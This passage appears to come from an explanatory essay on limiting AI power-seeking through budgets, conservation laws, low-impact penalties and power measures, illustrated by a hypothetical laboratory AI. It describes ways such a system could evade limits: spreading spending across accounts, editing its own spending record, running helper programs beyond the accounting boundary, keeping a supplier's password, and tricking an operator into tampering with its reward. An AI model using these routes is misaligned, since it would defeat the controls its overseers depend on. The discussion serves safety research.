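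Some control does not appear in any record. If the supplier's staff rely on the system's forecasts to decide what to stock, the system influences the stock without owning any of it or having access to the supplier's computers. The system could also spread its activity across several accounts, each within its own limit. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage AIs from setting up a separate company for each agent, but those costs would not discourage an agent that can open an account for free.

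A limit that refers to a ledger also depends on who keeps the ledger. Smith describes how, between 1945 and 1949, the East German administration blacked out old titles in the land registers or removed the pages, then wrote in new titles. Decades later, several people held titles to the same house, and on the island of Rügen as many as twelve people claimed the same property. If the laboratory's system can edit its own spending record, it can comply with any cap by changing a number. The designers have to keep the record where the system cannot alter it, so a limit on money relies on a separate limit on access.

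An ownership record can be wrong. Smith gives the example of a murderer who buries a homeowner in her cellar, changes the registration documents and passes as the new owner. Searle replies to such cases that anyone who says something is falsely recognised assumes that some preferred criteria should override what people currently accept. A human auditor can apply such criteria to a suspicious entry, but a system that has only the register must accept whatever it contains.

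Giving records legal force could make them more reliable. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, an action would legally count as an A-corp's only if the A-corp's certificate was attached to it. A contract without the certificate would not bind the company, so its trading partners would have a strong reason to insist on one. This would discourage unrecorded deals, but two laboratories could still swap solvent for machine time if neither ever needed a court to enforce the swap.

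### How current documents word limits on power

Scientists and AI companies mostly write limits on power in ordinary human terms. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing issued a statement known as IDAIS-Beijing. They proposed as a red line that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The word "unduly" permits some increases. A total ban would be unworkable, because a system gains some influence whenever it does a job well. Applying the rule therefore requires a judgement about how much power is appropriate.

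Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, relies on similar words. It says that Claude should not seek power in "unauthorized" ways and must never help anyone seize "illegitimate" forms of extreme control. It suggests judging legitimacy by whether people gain power through a fair process, remain accountable, and act openly. All of these judgments require knowledge of human institutions, and judging fairness also requires a moral view.

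The 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, prohibits a model from accumulating resources such as compute, data and credentials as ends in themselves. A designer could count these resources, but the rule depends on why the model accumulates them. If the laboratory system kept the supplier's password because it needed it for tomorrow's order, it would not break the rule. A system that kept the same password as an end in itself would, even though the stored data would be identical.

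Records can replace some of these judgements. An access list can often show whether an action was "unauthorized", although it will be wrong if a clerk added an entry by mistake. No existing record defines "unduly". Suppose the system orders a supplier's last ten drums of a reagent, within its credit limit and with a valid login. The order might be harmless, or it might leave a hospital without a chemical it urgently needs. Deciding whether the system has gained undue control over the supply requires knowing who else needs the reagent and how much their needs matter.

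Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, offer a reason to keep using such words. They argue that preferences, the usual mathematical stand-in for human values, fail to capture much of what those values mean. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. For the laboratory system, those people might agree on a credit limit and require it to ask before buying a supplier's last drum. The credit limit can be recorded directly, and so can the rule about the last drum if the supplier publishes its stock levels. A duty to leave enough for anyone who needs the reagent more would still have to be put into words, and the system would need to know something about people to follow it.

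## Hard budgets on compute, money and energy

A budget is the easiest kind of limit to give a system that has no models of people, because the system only has to keep a running total of what it uses. To follow a rule about leaving enough reagent for other people, it would have to know who those people are.

### Average caps and hard caps

The usual mathematical version of a budget is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It has states, actions and a reward function, like the formal model of goals described earlier, and a probability for each possible next state. It also has a cost function, which assigns to each state and action the amount used up, in dollars, kilowatt-hours or hours of processor time. The designers choose a budget *B*. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at each step and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the costs, the problem is to find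 the policy that will

maximise E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …] subject to E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …] ≤ *B*.

E stands for the average over all the ways a run could go, weighted by their probabilities.

This is a cap on the average, so a system can meet it and still occasionally spend far more. Suppose the laboratory system spends $10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise spends nothing. Its average spending is $100, which meets an average cap of $100. Requiring the system to stay within $100 in at least 99 per cent of runs would not rule out this policy, because it spends nothing in 99 per cent of runs.

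A hard budget forbids the policy. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define one with the condition

P(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ ≤ *B* for every step *k*) = 1,

which means that the running total never exceeds *B*. They prove that the best policies under an average cap can break a hard cap by any amount. Lowering the average cap to compensate can produce a policy that is far worse than the best one within the hard cap.

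Many versions also discount later costs, including the standard definition in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which weakens the cap further. If each hour of delay multiplies a cost by 0.9, then $10,000 spent after 44 hours counts as about $97. A system under a discounted cap of $100 could therefore spend $10,000 in every run by waiting 44 hours first.

The two kinds of cap have the same effect when the budget is zero and no cost is negative, because the average cost is then zero only if the system never incurs any. Designers who want to ban something completely can therefore use either kind with a budget of zero. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an average cap with a budget above zero lets some runs incur costs.

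A cap on average spending can also make it best for the system to act at random. If a drum of reagent costs $200 and the average cap is $100, the system may do best by tossing a coin and buying the drum on heads. It then spends twice the cap on heads, and meets the cap on average only because it spends nothing on tails. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) similarly describes how, when constraints apply to averages, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality. This principle holds that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Constraints on each individual run do not cause this problem. McMahan and Zhu show that randomness never helps under a hard cap, since some policy without it spends no more and earns at least as much.

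### What it takes to obey a hard cap

A system under a hard cap has to remember what it has spent. Suppose the budget is $100, and a delivery in the first hour costs either nothing or $100. In the second hour, a useful part is available for $100. The system can buy it without risking going over budget only if it remembers that the delivery was free.

McMahan and Zhu make the running total part of the state and remove any action that might push the total over *B*. This leaves an unconstrained problem that standard methods can solve. The laboratory's system would need a meter reading and a list of how much each action might use, but no information about people.

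Finding the best plan can still take an impractical amount of computation. The problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, and nobody knows a fast method that always solves it. With two budgets, such as money and electricity, even guaranteeing a plan close to the best is just as hard in general. McMahan and Zhu offer faster methods for designers who can tolerate a small overrun. Designers could set the budget slightly lower to absorb the overrun, but even a small reduction can matter a great deal, since a $99 budget rules out a $100 part.

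The rule against any action that *might* exceed the budget is hard to apply to money. An order on credit could lead to late fees, customs charges or a claim for damages, all of which are difficult to bound. If the designers count every conceivable charge, a strict hard cap may forbid all orders, but if they leave some out, spending is certain to stay within the budget only in their model. A prepaid card fixes the largest possible payment in advance, although it doesn't limit what a court might award.

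It also matters whether the limit acts before or after the agent overspends. McMahan and Zhu criticise set-ups that end a run when the agent goes over budget but let it keep the reward it has already earned, because this gives the agent a reason to overspend. A supplier creates the same incentive if it ships an excessive order and then closes the account. Refusing the order avoids this.

### Operating-system quotas and the accounting boundary

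Operating systems already enforce limits of this kind. On Linux, an administrator can give a group of programs 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100-millisecond period. The kernel, the core of the operating system, adds up the group's use and pauses the programs when they reach the quota, until the next period begins. The administrator can also cap the group's memory. If the group reaches that cap and the kernel can't free any memory, the kernel terminates one of the programs. The kernel enforces these limits with counters, a clock and comparisons of numbers, and needs no concept of a person.

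The kernel needs to know which programs to count. Linux also has an older limit that applies to each running program separately. If a program with a limit of 60 seconds of processor time starts ten helpers, each helper gets its own 60 seconds, so all eleven programs can use 660 seconds in total. Group quotas prevent this because a helper automatically joins the group of the program that started it.

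But the kernel counts use only on its own machine. In act (d), the laboratory system starts a helper program on another computer, so the laboratory's kernel doesn't count the helper's processor time. This is the problem of the accounting boundary, which determines what consumption counts against the system and over what period. A system can use helpers to get around penalties on gaining power in a similar way.

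The designers could draw the boundary around every program the system starts, and every program those programs start. They could also include everything that would not have happened without the system, but this would cover the electricity the supplier used to make the reagent and the power for a chemist's computer while she read the results. That rule is still value-neutral, because it depends on causes and not on what anybody wants, but nobody could measure everything it covers. Blocking all outgoing connections except the one to the supplier's ordering page would be more practical. The helper in (d) then couldn't start, unless the system found a way to start it through that page.

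The boundary also has to cover time. Under a cap of 20 kilowatt-hours per job, splitting one synthesis into two jobs doubles the allowance. The system could also charge a battery during one job and use it in the next, or start a helper that runs after the job has ended.

### Stocks, flows and refunds

The processor quota limits a flow, the amount used per period, while the memory cap limits a stock, the amount held at one time. As with caps on having and using, neither can replace the other. For example, a system that may keep only five drums of reagent can still use 100 a month if it uses each one promptly, and a system that may order only one drum a week will have 52 after a year if it uses none.

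A budget that allows refunds may not limit total use. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car whose fuel tank is the budget. Driving uses up the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. The hard cap ensures that the car never runs out of fuel, but it doesn't limit the total distance or the total fuel used. Similarly, if income counts as a negative cost, a system with a $100 budget could spend $100, earn $150, and then spend another $150. To limit total spending, the designers have to leave income out of the calculation.

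Refunds are another reason to check the total at every step. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), one kind of constraint caps the total cost at the end of every possible run. If repayments count as refunds, a system that borrows and spends $5,000 on Monday and repays it on Friday could satisfy that constraint, but it would break McMahan and Zhu's version on Monday.

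### What one kilowatt-hour can do

Energy seems a natural thing to limit because everything a system does uses some. One kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) would run a 700-watt accelerator, a chip that specialises in AI calculations, for about 1.4 hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip would perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time.

Physics would allow far more computation per kilowatt-hour. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One kilowatt-hour could therefore erase about 1.3 × 10²⁷ bits, or more than 200 million for every operation the accelerator performs. Nobody knows how to build hardware that comes close to this limit, but the amount of computation possible on a fixed energy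 budget could still grow a great deal.

Sending a message takes so little energy that an energy cap low enough to prevent a single one would also prevent most chemistry. If moving a gigabyte across the internet takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which is probably a generous figure, a 10-kilobyte message takes 3.6 joules, and one kilowatt-hour covers a million of them. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4,200 joules, enough for more than 1,100 messages.

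Yet one message could order ten drums of reagent or start a helper program. The system doesn't supply the energy for what happens next, because the supplier fuels its own lorry and the other machine draws its own power. Storing the password in act (c) takes even less energy, and the system may later use the password to do things that matter much more than the electricity used to store it. A cap on messages would make it harder to send thousands, but the system might need only one.

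### How the same compute budget buys more each year

What a unit of computation can produce may also change. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, the same compute budget can produce 3³ = 27 times as much after three years. If it falls sixfold each year, the figure is 6³ = 216.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much a model's ability increases with training compute, the computation used to build it. They put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale of ability and difficulty. They then measured the increase within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where the algorithms and data stayed the same. They used the result to estimate how much of the progress in leading models came from better algorithms.

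Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, with a range of 1 to 50. For the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, they estimate a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40. Under the first range, a fixed compute budget would be equivalent after three years to anywhere between the same amount of compute and 125,000 times as much. Much of the uncertainty comes from the LLaMA 3.1 models, which imply a much faster rate than the two older families. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that a single number can describe a model's ability and that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs.

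One estimate is that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of ability a year even if training compute stayed the same. Over three years this comes to 0.9 units, roughly the gap on the same scale between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (1.60) and OpenAI's later model o3 on its high setting (2.51). If so, a developer could make an advance of that size without exceeding a fixed compute cap. The estimate covers training, so it doesn't measure how quickly a cap on the laboratory system's own processor time would become less restrictive.

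Designers could lower the cap each year to compensate, but the range of possible rates is very wide. The rate would have to be fast enough to keep the system's abilities from growing but slow enough that the system could still do its job.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute as a rough indicator of risk. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

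President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. Its strictest requirements apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

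None of these thresholds is a hard budget, because developers may exceed them if they accept the extra duties. Lawmakers still had to decide which computation counts toward them. California counts the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The EU counts computation that developers use to improve a model before release, for example to generate synthetic training data.

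At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. The AI Act allows for such changes by letting the Commission adjust the threshold. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. The count of operations is value-neutral, but these decisions require people to judge how dangerous a model is.

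### Limiting effort and ability

Designers could try to build a system that has little use for additional resources, instead of capping its consumption. Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* that an AI with tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. He uses "taskishness" to mean trying to do only a bounded amount at every level of the AI's internal organisation.

Every level matters because a limited goal can still lead to unlimited effort. Bostrom's paperclip agent, for example, keeps checking its paperclips. A hard budget of 20 kilowatt-hours would eventually stop it, though it might use all 20 and look for more. A taskish agent would check the paperclips a reasonable number of times and stop. In the laboratory, the programs that weigh the compound and plan the synthesis would each also need a point at which they stop trying to reduce the error.

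Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that never searches for ways around a limit to one that searches and finds none. But he notes that greater material and cognitive power is useful for so many purposes that designers would have to remove the incentive to acquire it throughout the system. Limiting abilities selectively is also difficult, because a general AI may use the same mechanisms to think about very different things. If it has no separate modules for cars and planes, designers can't simply weaken one of them.

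This second problem also affects Bounded AI, a 2025 proposal to build systems that are very capable in one field but lack the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. The proposal would limit a system's effects outside its field more tightly than those inside it, and people could interrupt the system before it did serious damage. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is useful in one field but can't cause such a catastrophe by itself.

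The case for Bounded AI relied partly on the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, and it is unclear how long that unevenness will last. Critics also doubt that limited systems from some developers would be enough, because others could keep building more powerful ones. Supporters hope that useful limited systems would make more dangerous ones less attractive. Another criticism is that the proposal resembles existing work on corrigibility, which aims to make AIs accept correction. The reply is that a sufficiently limited system may not need to be fully corrigible.

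Bounded AI is harder to apply when the useful abilities are also the dangerous ones. Much of the skill of making 10 grams of a medicine would also help to make 10 grams of a poison. Designers would have to make a value judgment about which outcomes are unacceptable before they could choose which abilities to leave out.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI, an agent meant to have no reason to seek power in the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes of limited length and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends, and any remaining steps earn nothing.

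The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the rewards for that episode. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase the reward it is trying to maximise. It could still seek power inside the room.

The agent has to learn how its rewards work, however, and it could conclude that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. The agent might then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that would later change the stored number.

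To discourage the wrong explanation, Cohen and colleagues limit how much memory the agent's models of the world use during an episode. In their later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the agent considers a huge number of possible models and gives less initial weight to those that need more memory. If each extra bit of memory halves the weight, a model that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The models can use unlimited memory between episodes, so a model can save memory by ignoring the outside world during an episode and catching up afterwards.

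The proof relies on two main assumptions:

1. The agent's collection of models includes an accurate model of the world, and its collection of possible human strategies includes the one that its human mentor uses. The mentor takes over for some episodes so that the agent can learn, and does this less and less often.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent could affect its current rewards through the outside world needs more memory than the true model.

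Under the first assumption, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Under both assumptions, if the memory penalty is severe enough, the agent will almost certainly eventually settle on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

This would remove the incentive to acquire power, which an ordinary budget doesn't do. But the guarantee applies only eventually, and Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments about how the agent would behave before then. The agent is also impossible to build in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The evidence for the second assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared neural networks that performed well on ten simulated control tasks and found that larger environments tended to need larger networks. Two tasks with 24 state variables used networks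 400 and 1,600 units wide, while one with three variables needed only 8. They describe this evidence as preliminary and did not test the more relevant case of one environment contained within another.

A door sensor and a timer can enforce the episode limit without any information about human values. BoMAI would still learn a lot about people, because a person provides its observations and rewards. It would also have an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could safely fix this problem by trial and error. BoMAI could suggest a way to make the laboratory's compound, but it couldn't order reagent and wait for it to arrive, because that would require affecting the outside world during an episode.

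### Which of the five acts a budget stops

A hard electricity budget stops (a), as long as the system can't bypass the meter or the breaker. A money budget stops (b) if the order would exceed it and the supplier refuses such orders, so it relies on the supplier's ledger. An energy budget would do almost nothing to stop (b), because placing an order takes so little electricity.

Whether a compute budget limits (d) depends on which machines the budget covers. If it covers only the laboratory's own machine, the helper can run elsewhere without counting against it. A budget shared between both machines would limit how much the helper could do but wouldn't prevent it from starting. A budget of zero for unapproved outgoing connections would prevent the helper from starting, if the firewall worked.

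No practical budget on energy, compute or money would prevent (c), because storing a password uses very little of any of them. A cap of zero on stored passwords would require the system to tell passwords from other text. An access list would block the login but would not stop the system from storing the password.

A budget doesn't stop (e) either, since the system could ruin the shared stock with a few drops of water. The budget might even make (e) more likely. Suppose the system has to rinse a pipette with solvent before putting it into the shared bottle, and the solvent counts towards its budget. When the budget is nearly gone, the system could skip the rinse to save solvent and contaminate the stock as a result.

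## Limits based on conservation laws and thermodynamics

Budgets cap how much a system consumes. Designers could instead draw a boundary around a region and require that what leaves equal what enters. Scales and meters at the boundary would be enough to check this.

### What a balance rule limits

For any quantity in a bounded region,

change in the amount inside = inflow − outflow + production − destruction.

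Ordinary chemistry neither creates nor destroys mass, so for mass the last two terms are zero. If outflow must equal inflow, the mass inside the laboratory cannot change. When 3 kilograms of reagent and solvent come in, 3 kilograms of product, waste and vapour must go out. The rule therefore limits how much mass the laboratory holds, but not how much passes through it.

Chemical reactions produce and destroy substances, so requiring the amount of each substance to balance would forbid the synthesis, which turns reagent into something else. Requiring the amount of each element to balance would allow it, because the reaction conserves carbon atoms.

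For energy, the rule restricts almost nothing, because the system cannot use energy up. If 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity enter the laboratory, nearly all of it leaves as warm air, and the same would be true of 2,000. *Exergy* (Wall and Banhatti, 2011) points out that the Earth, too, radiates as much energy into space as it receives from sunlight. An AI that covered every continent with solar panels and computers could still satisfy an energy balance, because the electricity would end up as heat and leave.

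### Exergy and a kilogram of hot water

Equal amounts of energy can differ greatly in what they can do. In an example from *Exergetic Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2020), 100 watts of electric power can supply 100 watts of heat, but even a perfect engine could not turn that heat back into 100 watts of electricity.

Exergy measures this difference. It is the part of a system's energy that an ideal process could turn into work, given the temperature and pressure of the surroundings. Becattini (2022), in *Exergy of an open continuous medium*, notes that the exergy of an isolated system always decreases, which he thinks matches the usual meaning of a resource as something useful that runs out unless replaced. His balance equation for a region in large, uniform surroundings has a destruction term, equal to the temperature of the surroundings times the entropy (roughly, microscopic disorder) produced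 inside the region. A designer could cap this term. Unlike an energy balance, the cap would limit how much electricity the laboratory could turn into warm air.

Suppose the laboratory has 1 kilogram of water at 80 °C and the room is at 20 °C. The water gives off about 4.19 kilojoules for each degree it cools, or about 251 kilojoules over the 60 degrees to room temperature.

An engine running between the water and the room can turn only part of this heat into work. If the water is at temperature *T* and the room at *T*₀, both in kelvin, the largest possible fraction is 1 − *T*₀/*T*. At the start this is 1 − 293/353, or 17 per cent, and it falls to zero as the water cools. Adding up the work over the whole process gives

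exergy = *mc*[(*T* − *T*₀) − *T*₀ ln(*T*/*T*₀)],

where *m* is the mass and *c* is the heat needed per kilogram per degree. The result is about 23 kilojoules, or 9 per cent of the heat. An electric kettle that warmed the water from room temperature would have taken in at least 251 kilojoules of exergy and destroyed about 228 of them.

A kilogram of water at 80 °C has no exergy if its surroundings are also at 80 °C, and about 53 kilojoules if they are at −10 °C. Cold water in a hot room has exergy too, because an engine can run on the heat flowing into it. Exergy depends on the surroundings but not on what anyone wants to do with the water, so it is value-neutral. It also handles waste heat better than a measure of energy alone does.

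The surroundings are hard to specify in practice because the usual exergy formula assumes a very large environment with one fixed temperature and pressure, while the atmosphere's temperature and pressure vary. Researchers call this the reference environment problem. Wall and Banhatti report no agreement on which reference state to use, or even on whether materials can have an exergy at all. To avoid needing an outside environment, Becattini defines a region's exergy as its energy minus the energy it would have in equilibrium with the same entropy, but the result then depends on the choice of region.

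### Resources as what free operations cannot make

Resource theories in physics generalize the idea of exergy. A resource theory starts from a set of "free" operations, which an agent can perform without limit, and treats whatever those operations cannot make as a resource. *A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) gives this idea a general mathematical form. Doing nothing must be free, and so must any combination of free operations, in sequence or in parallel. A state is free if the agent can produce it from nothing using free operations.

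One of their examples comes from geometry. The free operations are drawing lines with a straightedge and circles with a compass. A drawing of a circle next to a square of the same area is a resource, because no series of these operations can produce it from a blank page, and having it makes many other drawings possible.

In the thermodynamic version, the agent may freely bring in anything already in equilibrium at the background temperature, carry out any transformation that conserves total energy, and throw things away. *The Resource Theory of Quantum States Out of Thermal Equilibrium* (2011) notes that these operations cannot do work on their own. An object is a resource only if it is out of equilibrium with its surroundings. *An introductory review of the resource theory approach to thermodynamics* (Lostaglio, 2018) gives the example of an object at 300 kelvin, which could drive an engine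 at the North Pole but not in a room at 300 kelvin.

These theories rank one resource above another if free operations can convert the first into the second. Some pairs cannot be ranked because neither resource converts into the other. Coecke and colleagues warn that a single number is then a crude summary, since one measure may rate the first resource higher while another favors the second. A cap on one such measure could therefore miss an important gain.

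Someone also has to choose the free operations. Lostaglio calls this choice a postulate of the theory and thinks the best one depends on the experimental limits a physicist wants to describe. Coecke and colleagues say a choice is physically interesting only if real constraints would restrict an agent to exactly those operations. For heat engines, most of the constraint comes from nature, because the surrounding air is free and abundant.

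The laboratory has no such obvious choice. Suppose its designers treat anything the equipment can do with room air and tap water as free. Reagent is then a resource. The supplier's password is also a resource, because no work at the bench will reliably produce that string, but a stranger's holiday photograph is a resource for the same reason. If the designers also make placing orders free, every drum in the supplier's catalogue stops being a resource. Even a small addition to what is free can leave no resources at all. Coecke and colleagues describe a quantum theory in which one type of state is free, and making any other state free as well lets the agent carry out every process, at least approximately.

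Lostaglio remarks that nothing would be a resource for an infinitely powerful agent. An agent that could teleport, for example, would not need fuel to travel. In a resource theory, a stronger system therefore has fewer resources around it, because more of its operations are free, while under the functional definition it has more. A limit based on a resource theory would need a fixed list of free operations; otherwise the limit would loosen as the system improved. A fixed list can be value-neutral even though the owners' concerns shape it, as a cap on kilowatt-hours can.

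### Why totals cannot tell seizure from storage

Suppose the designers settle on a boundary and a set of quantities to balance. The main objection to the resulting limit is as follows:

1. A rule that looks only at totals treats any two arrangements with the same totals alike.
2. Taking possession of something is often only a rearrangement. If someone moves a 12-kilogram gold bar from one vault to another on the same floor, the building contains as much gold as before.
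3. Copying information removes nothing from the original, and by Landauer's principle the copy could cost almost no energy.
4. So a rule about totals cannot tell whether the system has seized the gold or stored it for its owner, or whether it has copied the password at all.

Large seizures of resources usually have physical side effects, so a physical limit might catch some of them. Thieves need a lorry, and an AI system that took over a region would probably build things there. But the limit could not distinguish theft from legitimate use, because the owner's lorry would burn the same amount of diesel moving the same goods.

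Counting how much matter moves, instead of comparing totals, leads to a different problem. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AIs that change the world as little as possible, repeats an argument by Stuart Armstrong. In his example, an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison, so a limit on displaced mass would mainly restrict changes to the orbits.

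### Balances in every small region

Designers could address the gold example by drawing a boundary around each vault, so that the scales would register 12 kilograms leaving any one of them. As with the borrowed bottle, though, the weight would not show whether a thief or the bank's staff had moved the gold. A thief could also control the whole vault without moving any gold by changing the combination on the lock.

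This approach extends logically to requiring a balance in every small region. If the designers divided the laboratory into cells of one cubic centimetre and forbade any change in the mass of any cell, the system could not lift a flask, because the cells that the flask left would lose glass and gain air. It could not pour, weigh or stir either. Requiring each cell to have its original contents only at the end of the job would allow these movements, but the system would then have to put the reagent back on the shelf and would have nowhere to leave the 10 grams of product.

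A tolerance of 15 grams per cell would allow for the product, but it would also let the system remove 15 grams from each of the roughly 620 cells that the gold bar fills, more than 9 kilograms in all, and spread the gold thinly elsewhere. A cap on the sum of all the changes would prevent that, but it would have to be large enough to allow for the flasks and solvent that the job moves, so the system could still steal a few grams of catalyst without exceeding it.

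Exergy has a further problem in small regions, because the exergies of the parts need not add up to the exergy of the whole. Becattini shows this with two bodies at different temperatures. If one is a kilogram of water at 80 °C, the other is a kilogram at 20 °C, and the pair is insulated from everything else, then by his definition neither has any exergy alone, because each is already in equilibrium with itself. But an engine running between them could produce about 12 kilojoules of work. Exergies add up when all the regions are small and share the same large surroundings. This is a reasonable assumption for a laboratory bench but not for a large part of the atmosphere.

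The designers could exempt the flask, the shelf and the waste drum from the balance. The rule would then allow the job and forbid taking a bar from the vault. It would do so because the designers had listed the places where things may change, which amounts to describing the task in detail. It would still not forbid copying the password, since that need not move any measurable mass.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions

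Instead of requiring a balance everywhere, designers could check a large sample of facts about the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the objective

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is the score for its task, *R* is a penalty for changing the world, and *μ* sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on *u* but not on *R*, so that no success at the task can outweigh an arbitrarily large impact.

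Their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that a real possibility, they imagine that the signal to start the AI passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. They also put the AI in a sealed box, so that people cannot see whether it is on.

Any action has some physical effect, and chaotic processes such as the weather amplify it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ignore the positions of particles and describe each possible world by a list of chosen variables, *V*. One version of the penalty is

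*R* = max |P(*V* | on) − P(*V* | off)|,

the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any particular list of values. The AI calculates this from its own predictions, so unforeseeable effects count for little. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a very close election, and this counts as low impact because nobody could have predicted it.

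Armstrong and Levinstein choose variables that are as broad and diverse as possible, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think that millions or billions of variables would be necessary. They exclude any variable too directly affected by the AI being on, such as its own electricity use, although the whole county's use could be included if the AI's part were too small to distinguish from normal variation. The definitions can be rough. For example, the stock exchange figures could be defined as whatever signal comes down a certain wire, so the AI would not need the concept of a share.

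Taken literally, the formula can give a tiny penalty to an AI that controls many variables. Suppose there are 100 variables, each independently equally likely to be high or low if the AI stays off. Every list of values then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An AI that took complete control of 50 variables would raise the probability of some lists to 2⁻⁵⁰, which gives a penalty of only about 10⁻¹⁵. Comparing the variables one at a time would avoid this, since the chance of each controlled variable being high would change from 0.5 to 1 or 0. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that "softer" versions of the formula could also work.

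They also propose measuring whether knowing that the AI was on would change the expected value of many different utility functions. They suggest choosing these functions by trying to include everything that humans might care about. Another measure is how much of the evidence available decades later an ideal reasoner would need to tell that the AI had been on. They compare an AI that is hard to detect in this way to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace.

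The variables would probably change noticeably if an AI covered a continent with factories, whether the AI or a helper program built them. They would barely change if it stole one gold bar, copied a password or ruined a bottle of solvent. Adding the contents of every vault and bottle to the list of variables would help, but the designers would again be choosing which things matter.

Naiff and Goel think that this choice has to draw on human values, but they expect it to be easier than specifying those values in full. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a large change, though not on whether it was good. Armstrong and Levinstein instead rely on using a broad list, which may be enough for very large changes, since almost any varied list would include something that a takeover disturbs.

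A low-impact AI also has to be allowed to do something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large *μ* and lowering it until the AI acts, but they warn that the AI could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Even the news that it had acted might spread and affect policy.

One proposal is to divide a task between two AIs. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, one AI works out the horizontal aim of a laser and the other works out the vertical aim. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, and people can combine their answers to hit the asteroid. This fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on.

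## Measuring power as the ability to reach randomly chosen goals

A penalty on impact requires someone to decide which changes in the world count. Designers could instead measure what the system is able to do next. By this measure, a system has a lot of power if it could do well at almost any goal. Designers don't need to know the system's actual goal, because they can draw many goals at random and average how well it could do at each.

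### How Turner and colleagues define POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether people who expect AI systems to seek power are just projecting human instincts onto machines. They treated power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and defined it formally for a world with a finite number of states and actions.

The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there could do at one goal, so an obvious measure of power is the average optimal value over many random reward functions. This measure has two faults. First, it includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. If the flask already holds 10 grams, the system gets this hour's reward whatever it does next. Second, it grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by *γ*, a reward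 of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *γ* is 0.999.

Turner and colleagues correct both faults in their definition:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

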